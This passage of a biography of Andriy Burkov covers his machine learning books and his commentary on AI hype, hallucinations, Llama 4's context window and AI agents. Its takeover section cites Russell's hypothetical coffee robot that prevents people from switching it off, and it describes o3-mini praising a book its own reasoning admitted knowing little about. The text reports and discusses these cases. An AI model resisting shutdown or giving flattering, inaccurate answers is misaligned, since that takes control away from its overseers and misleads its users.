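2. **Collecting and labelling data:** gather emails and have people mark which ones are spam.
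3. **Engineering features:** turn each email into numbers, such as how often certain words appear.
4. **Selecting and training a model:** try several algorithms on the labelled emails.
5. **Testing:** measure the errors on emails that the algorithm has not seen.
6. **Deployment:** run the model on every incoming email, fast enough that nobody notices a delay.
7. **Monitoring:** check whether it still works after spammers change their wording.

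The first book mostly covers stages 3 to 5. A student can practise those on a ready-made dataset, where somebody else has chosen the problem and a failed model has no consequences. The second book adds the stages before and after. Kozyrkov particularly liked its coverage of mistakes, including how to detect them, what the system should fall back on, and how to deal with people who try to exploit the system.

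In her foreword, she calls the book "pretty good" but says it "cuts corners on occasion". She writes that she would recommend it even if it were much worse, because there were so few comprehensive guides to applied machine learning.

Burkov also put *Machine Learning Engineering* online for free. In *Syllabus*, Monogioudis (2023) chose it as a free supplement on engineering for a data mining course at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, with Géron's book as the main text. A bookseller's page for Burkov's book links to a Simplified Chinese edition.

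### The Hundred-Page Language Models Book

Burkov returned to the hundred-page format with *The Hundred-Page Language Models Book*. True Positive Inc. published the 156-page book on 15 January 2025, according to PrometheusRoot. Burkov felt that language models had become important enough for a book of their own, so using the format again would no longer seem like cheating. He calls the three books "a duology with a spin-off", with *Machine Learning Engineering* as the spin-off.

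Online shops already had dozens of books on large language models. Burkov thought most people had first heard of language models through ChatGPT, although research on them goes back to the 1960s. He wanted to show how the field had developed, so he starts with models that simply count words.

Burkov's example is the phrase "she rides a". If "horse" follows it 100 times in a collection of texts and "car" follows it 70 times, the model continues with "horse". If no other word follows it, the estimated probability of "horse" is 100/170, or about 59%. Counting works well for short phrases, and Burkov says phone keyboards still use it to suggest words. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are a trillion possible three-word phrases, and each additional word multiplies that number by 10,000. Most long phrases never occur in the collection, so there is nothing to count.

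A recurrent neural network avoids this by reading one word at a time and keeping a summary of what came before. In the simplest version, the Elman network, the new summary is

h′ = tanh(Wx + Uh + b)

where x is a list of numbers representing the current word and h is the old summary. The network learns W, U and b from examples, and the function tanh keeps every result between −1 and 1. The summary has a fixed size, however long the text is, so information from early words tends to fade.

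The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps a separate representation of each word instead. To process "it" in "She fed the horse because it was hungry", the model compares that word with the earlier words and gives each one a weight. The weights add up to 1, and a trained model might put most of the weight on "horse". The model then takes the weighted average of the words' representations, so its representation of "it" includes information about "horse". Burkov explains this process, called self-attention, in six steps.

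Readers also build and train these models in Python with PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. They run the code on Google's computers through Google Colab, which works in a web browser. Later they train a simple classifier to recognise emotions in text, then train a language model to do the same by writing the name of the emotion. They then train a language model to follow instructions in general. The book also covers hallucinations, copyright and methods for adapting a large model with less computation.

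The book has aged well partly because it starts with the older methods, and the basic ideas change slowly. It covers current systems less thoroughly. Models trained to reason through problems appear only in the final chapter, "Further Reading", and the table of contents lists no section on AI agents (language models that plan and carry out steps with software tools).

Tomáš Mikolov, who created the influential word2vec method for representing words as numbers, recommends *The Hundred-Page Language Models Book* on its sales page as a good start for newcomers who hope to improve on the state of the art. Vint Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet's basic protocols, calls it "a gem of clarity". The same page raises the number of languages for the first book to 12. It also says that Burkov's work has reached millions of practitioners and researchers, but doesn't explain how he arrived at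 that figure.

Leanpub also sells the material as *The Hundred-Page Language Models Course*, last updated in October 2025. It adds six quizzes, 27 exercises and nearly three hours of video interviews with Burkov. Leanpub made it from the book using its CourseAI software and human editing. The minimum price is $129, compared with $25 for the e-book. Burkov describes the course as "basically the book content" with these extras, for people whose employers would rather pay for a course than for time spent reading.

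## Public commentary on AI hype and AI risk, 2019 to 2026

Burkov had about 80,000 LinkedIn followers when he spoke to Leanpub in February 2019. By March 2025, his AI newsletter there had nearly 900,000 subscribers, according to the Super Data Science Podcast. Subscribing takes one click, so probably far fewer people read each issue. He also publishes *True Positive Weekly*, a weekly list of AI links, on Substack. It had hundreds of paid subscribers in June 2026, according to the newsletter directory Reletter.

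Gartner had strict rules about what its employees posted online, so Burkov held back while he worked there. He became more open on LinkedIn after Gartner sold the business, but he is still more careful there than on X.

His usual targets are chief executives and venture capitalists who predict which professions AI will replace next. In Pondering AI's *LLMs Are Useful Liars with Andriy Burkov*, a podcast episode probably recorded in 2025, he said these claims had no basis and wondered why so few scientists objected. He could think of only Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and himself. He also points out what the speakers have to gain. When Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls 2025 the year of AI agents, investors conclude that everyone will need more of Nvidia's chips. That incentive is a good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't make Huang wrong, so Burkov's case depends mostly on his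 technical arguments.

### The 2019 view of an AI takeover

Leanpub's host asked Burkov in 2019 whether he worried about AI taking over. Burkov thought the public was mixing up two meanings of "artificial intelligence". In his view, companies were using the term to sell products built around machine learning models, while people thought they were getting the long-imagined machine that can deal with people as they deal with each other.

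Burkov said that to take over, a machine would have to realise that it exists, understand its place on the planet and then decide whether it needs humans. He said the field was "nowhere even close" to this.

The main reply is that a machine can be dangerous without self-awareness. Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author on the AI textbook, makes this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). A chess program makes plans to defeat its opponent, and people can predict that it will win without knowing whether it is conscious. A more capable machine with a badly chosen goal could harm people in the same way. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

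In Burkov's description of the "singularity", someone writes a simple algorithm that is slightly more intelligent than anything before it, and just intelligent enough to improve itself. Each version then builds a better one, and with tens of thousands of processors this could happen very fast. He granted a "small chance" that someone would run such an algorithm before anyone realised how powerful it would become. He then spoke of self-awareness and self-improvement as a single threshold, although his own example requires only self-improvement.

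Burkov also discussed AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that became better at board games than any human by playing against themselves. Some people feared that a machine could train itself to kill in the same way. He answered that Go has very simple rules, so a program can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner. The outside world is noisy and unpredictable, and in 2019 nobody could reproduce the result there.

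His third argument was that machines can replace reflexes but not reasoning. An experienced driver can hold a conversation while steering through traffic, and a radiologist often spots a possible tumour at a glance. Burkov thought a neural network could learn both skills, and said it could already read some scans better than people. He said machines were not even close to doing jobs that required logic, calculation or asking other people for information, and he knew of no theory that would get them there soon.

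This argument had failed by July 2025, when Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked its proofs. The problems are new each year and cannot be solved by reflex. The contestants, who are among the best school-age mathematicians in the world, get four and a half hours for three of them.

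His point about AlphaGo has held up better. Mathematics is far harder than Go, but like Go, it has fixed rules. People or programs can also check whether a proof is correct, while a company that asks a machine to run a department has no such test of the machine's work.

### Useful liars

By 2025, Burkov was commenting mostly on large language models. He had tried using them to write his book about language models and found that they lied "all the time". When he corrected the earlier models, they retracted the answer and often gave him another false one. He said the newer ones, which reason before answering, often defended the first falsehood with several more. Chatbots have also told people that he is a Ukrainian footballer and that he used to work for Google.

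"Lie" is a loose word for this, because Burkov's explanation involves no intention to deceive. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each partly by chance from a list of likely candidates. Suppose it is summarising an article about potatoes, which makes "potato" likely, but the sentence so far makes "tomato" equally likely. If the model happens to pick "tomato", the rest of the summary has to continue from there. Burkov thinks reasoning helps because the model first writes a long set of notes, which can make "potato" more likely.

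Gaps in the training data cause other errors. An image classifier trained without pictures of a certain animal will always misidentify it. Language models have similar gaps, but companies rarely publish their training data, so users don't know where the gaps are. Burkov said that people know what a hammer can do but have no way of knowing what AI can do. He once built an application for translators in a weekend, including user accounts and billing, because the internet is full of similar code. He would expect much worse results with a driver for unusual hardware, since little code of that kind is public.

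He also told Pondering AI that language models are limited to the data they learned from. If he meant that they can only repeat what someone has already written, the Olympiad proofs are a clear counterexample, because the problems were new. It is still reasonable to expect more mistakes on subjects with little training data.

Burkov thinks that people have a rough sense of what they don't know and that language models lack it. As an example, he described asking OpenAI's o3-mini whether his new book was good. The model's visible reasoning mentioned that it had little information about the book but that Burkov had a great reputation. Its answer then said that experts and readers praised the book. This is a serious failure, but it doesn't quite prove his point, because the reasoning identified the gap even though the answer omitted it.

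Burkov still uses language models a lot, to proofread his writing, translate, and make his English sound less like Russian, but he rejects them for writing whole texts. They also save him months on software prototypes, as they did at TalentNeuron. Before asking for code, he has the model clarify his instructions and add missing details, then corrects the instructions himself.

Burkov's trust in a model's answer depends on how serious a mistake would be. He guessed that 80 to 90% of answers to basic questions would be reliable, which is often better than knowing nothing. For anything critical, he wants every claim verified. If a model drafts a proof for a scientific paper, for example, he thinks the scientist should read it line by line, send the mistakes back to the model, and be prepared to prove the theorem without its help. He still considers a faulty draft more useful than starting from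 nothing.

Experts benefit most from chatbots, since they can spot the errors. But Burkov doesn't discourage others from using them, because most people can't call a professor whenever they get stuck, and he considers a chatbot the closest substitute they have.

### Llama 4 and the 10-million-token window

In April 2025, Burkov made a similar argument about the limits of training when Meta released Llama 4. The dispute was about the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised a window of 10 million tokens for the smaller model, Scout, which is very roughly 7.5 million English words, or 75 novels.

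Burkov called this figure "virtual" in a post on X that VentureBeat quoted. He wrote that nobody had trained the model on prompts longer than 256,000 tokens, or about two novels, and that longer ones would usually produce poor output.

One reason to expect trouble is that a transformer's weights must still add up to 1, however many tokens share them. Suppose one token contains the answer and has a relevance score of s, while the other n − 1 tokens have a score of 0. The important token then gets the weight

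eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

With invented scores, the results look like this:

| Tokens in the window | Score of the important token | Its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 | 14 | 82% |
| 10 million | 14 | 11% |
| 10 million | 18.2 | 89% |

A score that works well at the training length is too low at 10 million tokens, because the other tokens together outweigh the important one. Multiplying the scores by 1.3, as in the last row, solves the problem in this simple case. Meta used a similar adjustment, called temperature scaling. Distance is also a difficulty, because most of Llama 4's layers use each token's position to track word order, and a model trained on 256,000 tokens has never compared two tokens millions of positions apart. Meta left position information out of some layers to make long distances easier to handle.

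Meta's announcement confirms much of what Burkov wrote. Meta says it pre-trained and post-trained Scout with 256,000 tokens and relied on the model to generalise to longer texts. But Meta also describes a "mid-training" stage between the two, which used special long-context datasets, and credits it with making the 10-million-token window possible. The announcement doesn't give the length of those texts. According to Hugging Face, Meta also fine-tuned the instruction-following versions to support contexts much longer than 256,000 tokens. Burkov's claim that no training prompt exceeded 256,000 tokens therefore goes further than the published information.

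Meta reported good results on two tests. In one, the model has to find a "needle", a piece of information hidden in a very long text. The other measures how well it predicts each next token in 10 million tokens of code, which a model can often do from the few lines just before the token. Neither test provides much evidence of how well the model does harder work, such as comparing statements from 50 different documents.

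However, FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* cited an early benchmark on which Llama 4 handled long contexts remarkably badly. The full window was also hard to use. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, found that available services limited Scout to between 128,000 and 328,000 tokens. Sama (2025), in *Meta’s Llama 4 Launch Exposed for Manipulating AI Benchmark Scores*, reports that even 1.4 million tokens required eight of Nvidia's expensive H100 processors, and that Scout's response to one long document in Willison's test fell into repetitive loops.

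Burkov was right to distrust the advertised number, but Willison's test doesn't confirm his explanation. Given those limits, the test document can't have been much longer than Meta's training texts and may have been far shorter. Scout seems to have had problems unrelated to the 256,000-token limit.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, responded to the wider criticism by blaming the uneven quality on services that were still adjusting their software. He also denied a rumour that Meta had trained the models on benchmark questions. In the statement as VentureBeat quoted it, he did not address the context window. Meta had also used a special, unreleased chat version of Maverick, the larger model, to take second place on LMArena, a ranking based on human preferences. LMArena said this was not what it expected from companies and changed its rules.

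After the launch, Burkov wrote on 6 April that disappointing models from Meta and OpenAI had shown that greater size no longer helps unless a company also trains the model to reason with reinforcement learning. He had explained this method a month earlier, when he called R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, probably the most important development since ChatGPT. During training, a program runs the code that R1 writes, or compares its mathematical answer with the known solution, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. DeepSeek could therefore create hundreds of thousands of exercises without paying experts to grade them.

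Llama 4 is a poor example for the general rule, because Meta says it did use reinforcement learning, with difficult prompts, and that this improved reasoning and coding. A few weak releases also can't establish that size has stopped helping. But Burkov was right to be interested in automatic checking, which may help explain why AI has advanced so far in mathematics.

Burkov's enthusiasm for DeepSeek also led him to exaggerate. He said that a user could spend $60 in five minutes at OpenAI's price of $60 per million output tokens, compared with $2 at DeepSeek. His figures support the price difference, but a million tokens is about 750,000 words, and no chatbot writes that much in five minutes.

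### Why he expects agents to fail

Today's AI agents are language models with access to software tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. Burkov's doctorate was about an older idea of agents. He summarises Russell and Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as something that acts in an environment, knows what actions it can take, and uses feedback to choose the next one in pursuit of a goal. He complains that companies now take an ordinary language model and simply tell it that it is an agent. The model can restate its goal, but this is no evidence that it can achieve it.

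Before the March 2025 podcast, Burkov told the host, Jon Krohn, by email that AI agents "won't fly". In the interview he made exceptions for collecting news and searching the web, which he expected agents to do well because their training data comes from the web. He later added that they might manage to book a hotel. But he joked that if a manufacturer asked an agent to find a replacement tractor part from a new supplier with different descriptions, it would certainly buy a part for a BMW.

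A company can do more than this example suggests. It could give the agent the parts catalogue and require a person to approve each purchase. The agent might still choose badly, but it wouldn't have to rely on information about tractors from the internet.

Burkov's other objection is that nobody can debug a group of agents working together. When an ordinary program crashes, a developer can pause it, run one instruction at a time and watch the values change. If 25 agents work together and the developer pauses one, the other 24 carry on. Inspecting the paused agent doesn't help much either, because nobody can read a neural network's calculations as a series of understandable steps. Burkov's conclusion is a little too strong, since developers can record the messages between agents and find where things went wrong, though they may still not learn why.

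People are also unreliable, and Burkov noted that organisations deal with this by requiring two people to turn two keys. If each makes a mistake in 5% of cases, independently of the other, both make one in only 0.25% of cases. Two copies of the same model have the same gaps in their training, so the second copy adds less protection. Burkov thought agents would first have to become as reliable as people.

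Reliability matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent's errors accumulate, as they did in TalentNeuron's automatic robot-builder. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without error only about 67% of the time. Burkov's caution is therefore most convincing for agents that work unattended. It gives less support to his broader prediction that agents won't succeed, because a person can often check the result before anything depends on it.

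### Planning and artificial general intelligence

When Krohn asked when AGI might arrive, Burkov compared it to teleportation. It might exist one day, but he knew of nobody with a clear idea of how to get there. He thought the key was to understand why humans can plan indefinitely far ahead. As he told it, a monkey that needs a stick to reach a banana will sleep on the stick to keep it for the next day. If no bananas appear for several days, it throws the stick away. A person would keep it just in case, and people also make plans for a climate they won't live to see.

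Burkov argued that language models only react and that even an agent's goal comes from the person who wrote its instructions. This describes most agents fairly, but it is little reassurance about safety, since Russell's coffee robot also got its goal from someone else.

Burkov's views had not softened by 23 June 2025, when he recorded Leanpub's *Andriy Burkov, Author of The Hundred-Page Language Models Book & Course* and explained why he thought the hype about AGI was premature. His detailed arguments about agents and AI-written proofs also date from 2025. His newsletter still came out weekly in June 2026, with links on subjects such as coding agents, but these don't show whether he has changed his mind.
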